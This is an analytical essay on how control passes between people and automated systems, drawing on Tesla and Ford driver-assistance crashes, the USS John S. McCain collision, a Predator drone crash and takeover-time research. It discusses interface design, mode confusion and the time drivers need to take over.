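The driver's wife, a Ford engineer, was in the passenger seat. According to the family's account in The Wall Street Journal, they were using BlueCruise when the truck began to drift out of its lane, and the driver tried to switch the system off but couldn't. When he tapped the brakes while merging onto an exit ramp, the truck sped up, hit a guardrail and rolled over. He told a court that the cruise control had malfunctioned, though he later paid a fine on a reduced charge.

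According to Ford, the truck's data showed that both systems were off for the last 20 seconds and that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator. The company also said that he had turned off cruise control himself, and that any confusion was about the pedals, not the automation.

If the family is right, the fault was mechanical or in the software, because braking should have ended cruise control and did not. If Ford is right, the driver had full control for 20 seconds, so there was no partial override. In that case, the driver pressed the wrong pedal, believed BlueCruise was still driving the truck, or both. That belief would be a failure of mode awareness, and a clearer sign that BlueCruise had ended might have helped. But the data Ford describes records only a foot on a pedal and can't show what the driver believed, and Ford has an interest in how people read it. The case can't support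 a conclusion about the interface until someone independent has examined the truck's records.

### Texas: engaged and overridden at once

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 drove down a residential street in Katy, Texas, went straight on where the street ended at a junction, and crashed into a house, killing a person inside. The driver told police that he had Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) switched on. Tesla classes this system as Level 2, despite its name.

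The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its first findings in July. *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports that the car was traveling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Before the crash, the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator to 100%.

This finding doesn't contradict what the driver had told police, although Associated Press (2026) contrasted the two and took the finding to suggest that the software was not to blame. The NTSB itself writes that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving at the time of the crash and that he had overridden it. These statements can both be true if the override was partial. When the driver controls the speed and the car may still be steering, the question "Was it on?" has no yes-or-no answer.

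The preliminary findings don't cover whether the system was still steering or why the driver pressed the accelerator. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reports that the driver says he passed out. If so, the car treated the weight of an unconscious man's foot as a decision to take over the speed. If he instead mistook the accelerator for the brake, the car treated an attempt to stop as that same decision. An accelerator press this extreme is a poor signal of intent, and a designer could design the car not to obey it automatically, for example by refusing full power near the end of a 30 mph street. That would limit the driver's authority in the rare case where flooring the pedal is right.

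The evidence indicates that the car's high speed came from the pedal, but it does not yet show whether a different interface would have prevented the crash. The NTSB has not named a probable cause, and its final report should take 12 to 24 months, according to Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*.

### Florida: 66 seconds after the last notice

Much more is known about a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019, because the survivors and Tesla disputed the facts in court for four years. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), issued by the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida in Benavides v. Tesla, separates the facts both sides accepted from those they disputed.

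George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a rural road with Autopilot on. Autopilot's cruise control had a limit of 45 mph away from highways. McGee pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph, while Autopilot kept steering. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing near it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

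When a driver overrode the cruise control for more than six seconds, the Tesla displayed a message that it would not brake. McGee's car showed this message 66 seconds before the impact, about a mile back at his speed. The override kept the cruise control from braking for that whole mile, but the message appeared at the start and only on the dashboard. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no audible warning of any of them. Both sides also accepted that Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before the collision, far too late to help someone looking at the floor.

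In a car without steering assistance, a driver who bends down for a phone soon begins to drift, which gives some warning. McGee's car kept steering after the partial override, and its steady lane position hid the fact that it was no longer ready to slow down. From the driver's seat, it behaved just as it would have with both functions working.

He may never have thought about that difference. After the crash he told police that he had been "driving on cruise". He testified that he knew the car would not stop for stop signs and that reacting to them was his job, but that he thought it would stop for a parked car. The two beliefs are compatible, and only the first kept him responsible for the junction. If he had been looking, he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds at 62 mph.

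It is less clear what else McGee switched off by pressing the accelerator. The two sides agreed that Autopilot stays engaged while the driver presses the accelerator by 20% or less, and that McGee stayed within that limit. They disagreed about whether he had temporarily disabled Autopilot's control of speed and distance, and the separate emergency braking. If lawyers and engineers with the car's data could not agree on which functions were active, a driver had little chance of working it out from a dashboard, which is a better argument against this interface than anything McGee did.

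Tesla told Fortune (2025) that the crash had nothing to do with Autopilot and that, like many since the invention of the mobile phone, it was caused by a distracted driver. Evidence in the record supports this. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot, and one of the plaintiffs' own experts accepted that McGee might have reached for his phone in any car. A louder notice might not have changed his behaviour either. Autopilot had given him 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months, and he often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again.

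The judge let the main claims about the design go to trial, holding that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot defective (Marquette University Law School, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*). In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the blame on Tesla, according to Electrek, and awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla (2025) asked the court to overturn the verdict, arguing that the car was not defective and that McGee alone caused the crash. The judge refused, and Autoblog expected the company to appeal (*Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*).

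The jury also heard about Tesla's marketing, its handling of data and other accidents, and it did not have to decide whether a repeated or audible notice would have made McGee look up. The verdict is therefore not a finding about one element of the display. The case does show that a driver's own action can leave a car without a protective function for over a minute, with no continuing sign noticeable to someone who isn't looking at the dashboard.

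### The recall of December 2023

Tesla changed some of this in December 2023, when it recalled more than two million cars in the United States because the safeguards on Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update. In its recall report, Tesla listed simpler ways of engaging and disengaging Autosteer, more prominent visual alerts, further checks when drivers used the feature off controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls, and suspension from Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to show they were paying attention.

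The extra checks are most relevant to a crash like McGee's. His owner's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, but the car let him use it on a two-lane country road with a stop sign at the end.

In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the update was adequate, after crashes in cars that had received it. The regulator noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. Making a safeguard optional weakens it, because the people who most need it can leave it off.

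The update and the later crashes don't show whether the simpler way of engaging and disengaging made anyone safer. Tesla changed the alerts, checks and penalties at the same time, so nobody can separate its effect on the crash rate from theirs. Easier engagement could even weaken the other measures. It removes one chance of switching on the wrong function, but it also lets drivers more quickly re-engage a system that has just warned them repeatedly.

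### Handing everything back at once

A manufacturer could avoid this problem by removing partial overrides. Any touch of the brake, wheel or accelerator would end both functions, and the driver would have to switch them on again. This would remove modes from the car rather than hide them from the driver, because the car would have only two states, assisted and manual. The driver could learn one rule for every control and use it to tell whether assistance was on.

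Kim and colleagues recommend that all the automated features switch off after a takeover request, so that the car always returns to manual driving. The survey supports them, since nine in ten respondents already expected to get full control back. The Gothenburg study is a partial counterexample, because its test car followed this rule and still surprised two drivers at their first request.

For actions that drivers start themselves, the same survey suggests the opposite. If they turned the wheel, 53.9% of respondents expected the car to go on controlling the speed, and 52.9% expected it to keep its distance. If they pressed the accelerator, 44.4% expected it to go on steering. If a Level 2 car handed back everything after either action, these drivers would make the dangerous mistake of expecting it to do something it had stopped doing.

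Suppose instead that the pedals returned only speed and distance control to the driver, and the wheel returned only steering. The largest group with a dangerous false belief would then be the 27% who expected the car to keep its distance after they accelerated. More people would think they had a task that the car was still doing, but fewer tasks would go undone. Returning everything at once is a simpler rule, but it leads to worse mistakes among people who haven't learned it.

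Drivers might learn this quickly, and these percentages describe first expectations, not habits. But if a touch on the brake also ends the steering assistance, they have few chances to learn it safely. For example, a car 1.8 metres wide might be taking a bend with a radius of 500 metres at 100 km/h, in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane. If the front wheels straighten when the assistance ends, the car reaches the edge of the lane in about one second. A driver with both hands on the wheel will hardly notice the change, but takeover times in simulators suggest that a driver in a hands-free car needs longer than that just to take hold of the wheel.

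Losing cruise control is gentler, but it also causes problems. If the car stops holding its speed whenever the driver corrects the steering, it will slow down on the motorway, showing brake lights only if the motor brakes strongly. Drivers who find this annoying may stop using the system, or they may avoid small steering corrections so that cruise control stays on. Avoiding corrections would be worse, because they are a sign that the driver is still taking part.

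An all-or-nothing hand-back is therefore best when the car initiates it and the driver has time to respond. When the driver brakes or steers unprompted, it's safer for the car to keep the other function until it detects that the driver has taken that over too. For example, a hands-free car could end cruise control when the driver touches the brake but keep steering until it senses hands on the wheel. This leaves the car in a partial mode for a few seconds, so it has to show that mode clearly, preferably with a sound when the mode ends.

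### Sharing the wheel or trading it

All these rules assume that at any moment either the person or the machine has each task. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debate whether this is a good assumption. Under traded control, the driver and the car do the same task at different times, while under shared control they do it together. The three had debated this in front of students for ten years, and the paper keeps that format, with one of them arguing each side.

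The argument focuses on haptic shared control, in which motors push on the steering wheel or pedal to guide the driver. The steering wheel stays connected to the road wheels, so the driver can feel the motors' force and push back. A warning sound doesn't count as sharing, because the driver must still act alone. The F-35B's computers don't count either, because they do something the pilot couldn't do without them.

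Supporters of shared control start from the problems of supervision that Bainbridge described. They argue that a driver who keeps holding a gently moving wheel never drops out of the task and so doesn't have to be brought back into it. If the car begins to follow the wrong line, the driver feels it through the wheel before finding a symbol on the dashboard. David Abbink and others have argued in earlier work that the whole purpose of haptic guidance is to help drivers catch such errors, rather than to improve steering in normal conditions.

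Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou pointed out in 2011 that shared control performs only slightly better than driving by hand. If the driver has to keep working, the machine has relieved them of little, and human lapses remain possible throughout the drive. Traded control can instead give each task to whichever party does it better. In a takeover, the driver takes control from the car. Automatic emergency braking does the reverse, taking over the brakes when the driver is too slow.

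The evidence is too lopsided to settle this. De Winter and colleagues cite a review of 129 experiments on how fast drivers take over from automation and another of 189 studies on the design of takeover warnings. Nearly all of this research is about traded control, and they found only a few studies that compared shared and traded control directly. There is also little experimental evidence for the loss of skill that supporters of shared control hope to prevent, because a proper test would need one group of people to give up automation for a long time while another kept using it.

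The debaters did agree that trading control works better where the surroundings are simple, and sharing it works better where they are moderately complex. This is plausible, because on an empty motorway the car rarely needs correcting, so the driver gains little from sharing control. On a road with worn markings and parked vans, corrections are frequent, and a formal change of control for each one would be hard to tolerate.

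The distinction between trading and sharing control also explains part of the confusing table of cars. According to Kim and colleagues, Tesla's steering system has full authority over the wheel and switches off completely when the driver overrules it, which is trading. Most of the others have limited authority and only assist, so the driver can briefly overpower them without switching them off, which is closer to sharing. Both rules make sense within their own scheme, but the driver sees a similar steering-wheel symbol in either car, with no indication of which scheme applies. Most cars also mix the two. De Winter and colleagues point out that a driver who combines steering guidance with adaptive cruise control shares the steering but trades the speed.

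The driver and the machine could share the pedal as well. Engineers have built accelerators that press back against the foot when the car gets too close to the one ahead. McGee was looking at the floor and his car displayed its only notice on the dashboard, but his foot was on the accelerator. If the pedal had pushed back when the car detected the stop sign, he would have felt it. Nobody has shown that he would have reacted in time, but such a pedal would warn the driver through the same control he is using to override the machine.

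### Guidance that fades

Haptic guidance also offers a way to soften a takeover. Instead of switching the steering off, the car can reduce its share gradually. In the simplest version, the total turning force on the wheel is

T = T_driver + w × T_car

where T_car pulls the wheel towards the angle the car would choose, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. An abrupt hand-back drops w from 1 to 0 at once. A fading one lowers it over several seconds, so the driver feels the car's intended line while taking up the load.

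What lowers w, the car's share of the steering, matters more than the gradual fading itself. If w falls with time, the guidance disappears whether or not the driver has a grip. At w = 0.5 the car may still seem to be steering but be unable to hold a bend by itself, which would make this the most deceptive partial mode. If w falls only as the driver applies more force, the car keeps its share until the driver takes it, but a driver whose hands only rest on the wheel may never finish the takeover. If the driver has to swerve, w must drop at once, because the guidance would otherwise pull towards the old lane.

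There is little evidence on how people respond. Maggi (2022) ran two driving-simulator experiments on handovers with different levels of steering assistance. After drivers had spent time out of the loop while the car drove, either the car or the driver started the transition. Drivers who had started it themselves were generally more engaged with the steering afterwards. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' view that a transition is safer when the party that starts it also ends up in control. It also suggests that one schedule for fading out the assistance won't suit both cases. A driver who has deliberately taken the wheel probably needs less help, and has more reason to resent it, than one responding to an alert.

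Maggi studied only non-critical transitions. The guidance takes seconds to fade, so fading suits a planned motorway exit much better than a stationary vehicle ahead, where the driver may have to turn the wheel against the guidance before it has faded.

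## Passing control between consoles: the USS John S. McCain collision

Control can also pass between two people at different consoles, where software determines whose wheel moves the rudder. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the crew of the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain made such a transfer by accident while overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the Singapore Strait. The destroyer turned left into the tanker's path, and the collision killed ten sailors and injured 48.

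The main investigation report is the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019). The boating magazine PassageMaker reprinted the report's 27 findings. According to them, the crew believed they had lost steering, but the steering system never malfunctioned.

### Five places to steer from

*Collision between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, explains how the ship's steering and propulsion system, which dated from 2016, worked. The crew could steer from five stations, including the helm and the lee helm, which were next to each other on the bridge. The helmsman normally controlled both steering and speed, but in demanding waters the lee helmsman took over the speed. The helm had a physical wheel, while the throttles were sliders on a touch screen.

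In the computer-assisted steering modes, two people in different places had to act before steering could move from one station to another. In backup manual mode, any station could take control by itself. The captain had ordered backup manual mode about 45 minutes before the accident.

According to Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, the captain told the NTSB that he believed backup manual mode gave a more direct link between the console and the steering, and that other captains preferred it too. The Navy's written guidance named a computer-assisted mode as the normal one. Backup manual mode also removed the safeguard against one station taking the steering unilaterally. The captains' preference is still easy to understand, since having less machinery between wheel and rudder sounds simple and safe.

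### From the order to the collision

At about 05:19, the captain noticed that the helmsman was struggling to hold the course while adjusting the throttles, and ordered the lee helmsman to take over the throttles. The table follows the timeline in the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*.

| Time | Event | Ship's course |
|---|---|---|
| 05:20:39 | The lee helm takes the steering, and the rudder centres | 230° |
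| 05:20:47 | The lee helm takes the left propeller | – |
| 05:21:00 | The helmsman reports a loss of steering to the officer in charge | 229° |
| 05:22:04 | The lee helm takes the right propeller | 216° |
| 05:22:07 | The lee helmsman slows the left propeller only | – |
| 05:23:01 | Aft steering, a station near the stern, takes the steering | 194° |
| 05:23:16 | The helm takes it back | – |
| 05:23:24 | The lee helmsman matches the throttles | 183° |
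| 05:23:27 | Aft steering takes the steering again | – |
| 05:23:58 | The tanker hits the destroyer's left side | about 177° |

It remains unclear who transferred steering to the lee helm. The lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate both told investigators that they had been trying to transfer thrust. After the transfer, the lee helm controlled the steering for more than two minutes, apparently without anyone there realising it.

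The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right to compensate for the current. When the rudder centred, the ship began to turn left at about a quarter of a degree per second, and his wheel no longer had any effect. The software had disconnected the wheel, but from his seat this looked the same as a breakdown, so he concluded that the steering had failed.

The officers accepted the helmsman's report and responded as if the steering had failed mechanically, although the person sitting next to him had control of it. They switched to the reserve steering units, sent sailors to aft steering and turned on the lights that mark a ship unable to manoeuvre. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau points out that nobody on the bridge checked whether the steering had failed.

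The console also had an emergency button that would have returned steering to the bridge crew. The NTSB concluded that pressing it would probably have prevented the collision. According to Soule, the helmsman didn't press it because he thought it would send control to aft steering. The officer of the deck, who was in charge of the ship's safety and navigation, skipped this step because she believed the system was already in backup manual mode. This was a mode error, because the accidental transfer had switched the system to a computer-assisted mode about 20 seconds before she heard of the problem.

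The throttles made the turn worse. They were normally "ganged", so moving one moved both, but transferring them to another station undid the link. The lee helmsman also received control of the two propellers 77 seconds apart, so for over a minute each station controlled one. When the captain ordered the ship to slow, the lee helmsman reduced the left propeller to 44 revolutions per minute, while the right one stayed at 87 and pushed the bow further left.

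As a rough estimate from the Navy's figures, the throttle mismatch probably added about 14 degrees to the ship's total turn of 53. The ship turned about 33 degrees while the throttles were mismatched, and at its earlier rate it would have turned about 19 degrees in that time. Without the mismatch, the ship would still have moved towards the tanker's path, but more slowly.

The last three transfers of steering took place within 26 seconds. When aft steering took control for the second time, its console was still set to 33 degrees of left rudder after a steering test, so the rudder briefly went the wrong way again. The Washington Examiner's *’30 seconds’* reports the NTSB's conclusion that the crew could still have avoided the collision half a minute before impact, which is almost exactly when this happened. (The US Navy calls it the fifth transfer of steering, but its timeline lists only four.)

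### What a lever tells the hand

The NTSB found that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* quotes the agency's reasoning that an operator who can't feel a mechanical control move, or see its position, can miss important feedback. A sailor slowing a ship with two levers side by side can push both with one hand, and will see and feel it if one stays behind. On the McCain's screen, one slider moved both propellers or only one, depending on whether the throttles were ganged. The screen had an indicator for this, but the technical manual did not explain what it meant.

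The bridge displays did show the mismatch between the propellers. NTSB investigators who visited a similar destroyer could see the displays of propeller speed and pitch from almost anywhere on the bridge. Yet nobody on the McCain noticed the mismatch for over a minute. The executive officer, the second in command, saw only that the ship was slowing less than he expected. A lever would have given the crew no more information than these displays, but the lee helmsman would have had that information at the moment he made the mistake.

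A physical control does not guarantee that the operator is in control, though. The helmsman had a physical wheel, but it misled him because the software no longer responded to it. Mechanical throttles would have made the mismatch less likely, but would not by themselves have prevented steering control from passing to another station.

Mechanical levers might have helped indirectly. If one pair had stood between the two seats, the lee helmsman could have taken over speed control by putting a hand on them. The crew would then have had no reason to open a transfer menu, where they could transfer the steering by mistake. Where the levers are and whether both seats share them matter as much as whether they are mechanical.

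### Whether the screens showed who had control

In its 27 findings, the NTSB blames the screen design in general terms but does not state whether the screens showed which station had the steering. The answer affects which remedy makes sense.

If the screens did show that steering had been transferred, the information didn't help the helmsman. He was busy with a wheel that had stopped responding, and he had no reason to suspect the transfer because the captain had ordered only thrust to be moved. He would have been in much the same position as the 747 pilots who looked at a false mode code without noticing that it was wrong. A larger label might have helped a little, but teaching him to check it first would have helped more.

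If the screens did not show the transfer of steering control, this was the most dangerous form of hiding states. The helmsman's user model was wrong about how the ship would respond to the wheel, and he could not have found the error by watching the display more closely. He could only have asked the sailor beside him, who also didn't know that control had moved.

Neither the helmsman nor the lee helmsman knew that steering had moved to the lee helm. A sound and a message at both stations, such as "steering now at lee helm", would have alerted them without their having to look for a label. A transfer of steering in a shipping lane is rare and important enough to justify an alarm, though an alarm on every transfer would be a nuisance if crews moved control often.

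### Training, oversight and design

The NTSB's announcement, *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), gave the probable cause as a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It listed three contributing factors, which were the bridge team's loss of situation awareness, its failure to follow the emergency procedure, and the use of backup manual mode. The design of the touch screens appears among the findings but not in this statement of cause.

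Strong evidence supports putting training first. The helmsman had joined the Navy only that February. The lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate were on loan from a ship with a different steering system, and the captain had approved the boatswain's mate's qualification on the day he arrived. Sailors could qualify without showing they could transfer control between stations, and the ship's written procedures didn't explain how. The 14 people on the bridge had averaged about five hours of rest in the previous 24.

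Other destroyers' use of these screens in backup manual mode also supports the NTSB's view. If the equipment alone were enough to cause a collision, there should have been more collisions. But a brief accidental transfer in open water would do no harm and might never be reported, so the absence of other collisions doesn't show that such transfers were rare.

Some of the evidence about training is also evidence about the design. According to the US Navy, the senior officer responsible for the training standards did not understand how to transfer steering between consoles. Better instruction could have corrected this, but a routine operation is probably too complicated if even the person responsible for the standards misunderstands it. Training also has to be repeated as crews change, whereas a requirement for two people to complete a transfer applies to every crew.

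The NTSB is right to emphasize oversight in explaining why this crew was unprepared, but it plays down how little the crew had to do wrong. One wrong selection on a screen turned a sensible order from the captain into an emergency. The oversight and design explanations also overlap, because the Navy approved the screens.

Only one of the NTSB's seven recommendations directly concerns design. In it, the NTSB asks the Navy to follow an established engineering standard when it modernises such systems. The most useful recommendation may be to use computer-assisted steering except in an emergency. This restores the two-person safeguard without new equipment, though it relies on captains giving up a mode they liked.

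### The return to mechanical throttles

The Navy surveyed its crews after the collision, and *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (USNI News, August 2019) reported that sailors overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. The Navy planned to start returning destroyers to physical throttles and a traditional helm within 18 to 24 months. The sailors' preference agrees with the NTSB's reasoning about feedback, but it doesn't prove that mechanical controls are safer, since some captains had liked backup manual mode too.

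About 60 destroyers were due to get physical throttles, according to Marketplace's *For US Navy destroyers old controls might be safer than new tech* (2019). TechSpot named USS Ramage as the first to be converted, in the summer of 2020, and USS Ted Stevens as the first new ship with physical throttles. It isn't publicly clear how many ships the Navy has converted.

The Navy is also replacing the software. Ell (2025), in *First Group of DDG-51 Arleigh Burke-class Guided-Missile Destroyer Sailors*, describes training for the crew of USS Delbert D. Black, the first destroyer to receive a control system that the Navy developed for aircraft carriers. The crew practised on a copy of the bridge where instructors can simulate faults. Ell doesn't mention throttles, so the article isn't evidence that the throttle conversions are on schedule. But new software can address the transfer of steering in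 a way that levers can't.

The Navy wants this system to reduce the differences between its ships, but during the conversion it adds another version to a fleet that already has at least two. Sailors who move between ships in that period will have the same problem as the McCain's lee helmsman, who had learned on another ship's console.

### A drone with two identical consoles

A drone crash eleven years earlier shows that levers can cause problems of their own. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B belonging to US Customs and Border Protection was flying near Nogales, Arizona. According to the NTSB's report, its ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator, and either console could control the aircraft.

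The consoles had the same levers, but their functions differed. One lever controlled the engine's fuel supply on the console flying the aircraft and the camera's iris on the other. The camera operator normally left it in a middle position, which on the flying console meant "fuel off".

When the pilot's console froze, he transferred control to the second one. Under the checklist, he should have matched the lever positions first, but he was in a hurry and didn't. The engine stopped as soon as the transfer took effect. He saw that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why, and it crashed in the desert without injuring anyone.

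The NTSB listed the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor, and cited the consoles' repeated freezing as a factor. As in the McCain report, human performance comes first in the statement of cause. But the pilot had to remember to move a lever by hand because the designers had merged two controls into one and given it a different function in each mode.

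Anyone could see and feel the lever's position, but this didn't help because the position was correct for the camera and began to control the engine only when the mode changed. A slider on a screen could have avoided this by jumping to the current fuel setting at the moment of transfer. Designers can do the same for a physical lever by adding a motor that moves it into place.

In both accidents, the underlying fault was that the receiving console's old setting took effect immediately. This cut off the Predator's fuel. On the McCain, the rudder lost its correction for the current when steering moved to the lee helm, and swung left when control moved to aft steering for the second time. Control engineers call the alternative "bumpless transfer", in which the new controller starts from the value the old one was using. It would have kept the McCain's rudder slightly to the right and the Predator's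 fuel on, even if nobody had noticed the transfer.

### Saying who has control

To prevent confused transfers, the FAA teaches pilots who share an aircraft's controls to use a three-step spoken exchange. The pilot giving up control says, "You have the flight controls." The other replies, "I have the flight controls." The first pilot then repeats, "You have the flight controls," and looks to check that the other is flying. The first pilot doesn't let go until the other has confirmed, so that someone is always flying.

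On the McCain, the standard exchange would probably not have been enough. The sailors were trying to transfer thrust, so they could have confirmed that transfer to each other without mentioning the steering, which also moved. They would have confirmed that they agreed with each other without checking which console controlled the steering. A better routine would be to name both tasks ("I have thrust, you have steering") and then turn the wheel slightly to test that the steering had stayed where it was supposed to. The helmsman would have found the problem within seconds and known that it started with the transfer.

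Such routines can also fail under stress. In the last minutes of Air France Flight 447, the pilot who had been monitoring announced that he was taking control. The other pilot took it back almost immediately without announcing it. The A330's two sidesticks don't move together, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing.

Hospitals have tested a slower version of the same idea. Under a programme called I-PASS, doctors going off shift describe each patient in a fixed order, and the doctor taking over then summarises what they have heard. In a 2014 study of nine hospitals, Starmer and colleagues found that medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients by 30% after the programme began. The hospitals introduced training and new written handover documents at the same time, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the summary. It does suggest that a handover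 works better when the receiver has to show what they have understood instead of just saying "I have it".

A machine can enforce part of this by completing a transfer only after both sides have acted, as the McCain's system did in its computer-assisted modes. This check doesn't depend on anyone remembering it, and it applies to the function actually being transferred, even if the crew are talking about a different one. But it can't be required in every case. If the Predator's ground station had required confirmation from the frozen console, the pilot could not have taken control at the other console.

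A transfer therefore needs a way to bypass the second confirmation when a console or its operator can't respond. On the McCain, the emergency button did this. Backup manual mode made the bypass available all the time, so a sailor could use it without intending to or knowing that there was a confirmation to bypass. The Predator checklist provided for a second person by calling for a pilot in each seat before the switch. Someone at the second console who knew what its lever was about to do could have moved it in time.

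## What speed changes

The crew of the John S. McCain had more than three minutes between the accidental transfer of steering and the collision, but a driver on a motorway may have only a few seconds. At 130 km/h, a car travels 72 metres during a two-second glance at a display and 361 metres during a ten-second takeover. At 60 km/h, these distances are 33 and 167 metres.

### How long drivers take

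The most widely used figures come from a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which covered 520 takeover cases. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A vehicle at 130 km/h travels 25 metres in the shortest of those times and 715 metres in the longest.

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 papers to find out how much time a car should give the driver to take over. In the studies they compare, timing usually stops when the wheel has turned by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by more than 10%. The driver has then only begun to act, and the car is still moving at almost full speed.

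An average is a poor basis for a time budget because most drivers respond fairly quickly while a minority take much longer. In an experiment by Melcher and colleagues that the review lists, drivers travelling at 100 km/h had ten seconds to take over. They took between 1.4 and 6.7 seconds, with a median of 3.5. If they had been given the seven seconds that many simulator studies allow, the slowest driver would have had 0.3 seconds left to avoid the hazard.

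The slowest driver might have hurried, though, because takeover time depends partly on how much time drivers are given. In a study by Wu and colleagues, drivers took 2.07 seconds on average when given 3 seconds and 3.47 when given 11, so an average measured with one time budget can't simply be applied to another. A driver who responds quickly under pressure may also still have needed more time, since Liang and colleagues report that drivers with short budgets tend to overreact and control the car worse.

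Drivers also take longer to take over in dense traffic. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues at 120 km/h, young drivers with nothing else to do took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A car travels about 31 metres in the extra 0.94 seconds. Talking on the phone made less difference than traffic did. Older drivers were about as quick as younger ones in that experiment, but in another they took 4.33 seconds, compared with 3.61 for younger drivers.

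Takeovers on real roads look faster. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases that four manufacturers reported. But these were test cars, and their drivers' job was to watch the road, so the figure is weak evidence of how quickly a car owner who is reading would take over.

### How much time higher speed requires

Speed also affects what the driver has to do after responding. A car travelling at speed v that brakes with a steady deceleration a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. It would cover that distance in v/(2a) seconds at its original speed, so the time budget for stopping before an obstacle is

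time budget = takeover time + v/(2a)

The table assumes firm braking at 6 m/s² on a dry road. It compares a driver who takes the average 2.72 seconds with one who takes 6.7 seconds, as the slowest driver in Melcher and colleagues' experiment did.

| | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Braking distance | 23 m | 109 m |
| Time budget for the average driver | 4.1 s | 5.7 s |
| Distance at which the request must come | 68 m | 207 m |
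| Time budget for the slow driver | 8.1 s | 9.7 s |
| Distance at which the request must come | 135 m | 351 m |

More than doubling the speed adds only 1.6 seconds to the time the driver needs, but the car has to recognise the obstacle from two and a half to three times as far away. Higher speed therefore increases the demands on the sensors more than those on the driver. The difference between drivers also matters more than the difference between speeds, since seven seconds is enough for the average driver at 130 km/h but too little for one who responds slowly at 60 km/h.

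Stopping is the simplest case. A driver who changes lanes instead may need less distance but has to check the mirrors first, and a driver who only has to stay in the lane needs no braking distance. The calculation is still consistent with an experiment by Tanshi and Söffker, who found that seven seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h.

Researchers have mostly recommended more time than this minimum. Across the studies they compared, Liang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average recommended budget 6 seconds longer. They call the extra time the takeover buffer and suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. This ratio is uncertain because the researchers in each experiment could only recommend a budget they had tested. Du and colleagues, for example, tested 4 and 7 seconds and recommended 7, so their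 comparison can't show whether 6 would have been enough.

A takeover request can also come too early. Drivers who see nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm, and beyond some point extra seconds no longer make takeovers safer. Liang and colleagues describe the relationship as an inverted U, in which results improve with more time and then get worse, but they don't quantify it. They propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. This would suit slow drivers better than a fixed lead time, provided that the prediction is correct and the car detects the hazard early enough to adjust when it makes the request.

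### Why an airliner has more time

An airliner in cruise covers about 250 metres a second, seven times as much as a car at 130 km/h, but there is usually nothing nearby to hit. Where controllers have radar, they typically keep aircraft at least five nautical miles (9.3 km) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and the ground is about ten kilometres below. If the autopilot stops working, a properly trimmed aircraft tends to keep flying much as before. The time budget depends on speed, but also on the distance to the nearest hazard and how quickly things go wrong.

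Several features of an autopilot's interface rely on these conditions.

| Feature | What makes it workable in cruise | What happens in a car |
|---|---|---|
| Short mode codes that can change without a sound | Two trained pilots check them, often with minutes to spare | One untrained driver has to notice a small symbol within seconds |
| An autopilot that disconnects at once, with an alarm | The aircraft stays roughly on its path while a pilot takes the controls | The car can leave its lane in a bend after about a second |
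| Written fault messages and checklists | One pilot flies while the other reads | The driver has to look away from the road to read |
| Exceptions explained in a manual | Pilots train on the aircraft type and return to the simulator regularly | The owner may never have read the page |

A car with a display as tidy as a flight deck's still lacks the second pilot and the empty airspace. Pilots miss mode changes too, as the 747 experiment showed, but in cruise they usually have time to correct the mistake. They don't have that time near the ground, so crews prepare in advance for automatic landings in fog. They have set heights at which they must break off the landing if something fails, rather than trying to work out what a fault message means fifty feet above the runway.

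### Air France 447: minutes to act, but no clear picture

More time helps only if the crew can find out what is wrong. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reported in 2012 that iced-up speed sensors made the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnect at 35,000 feet. The crew then had 4 minutes and 23 seconds before the aircraft hit the sea, which is longer than drivers get in almost any takeover from an automated car.

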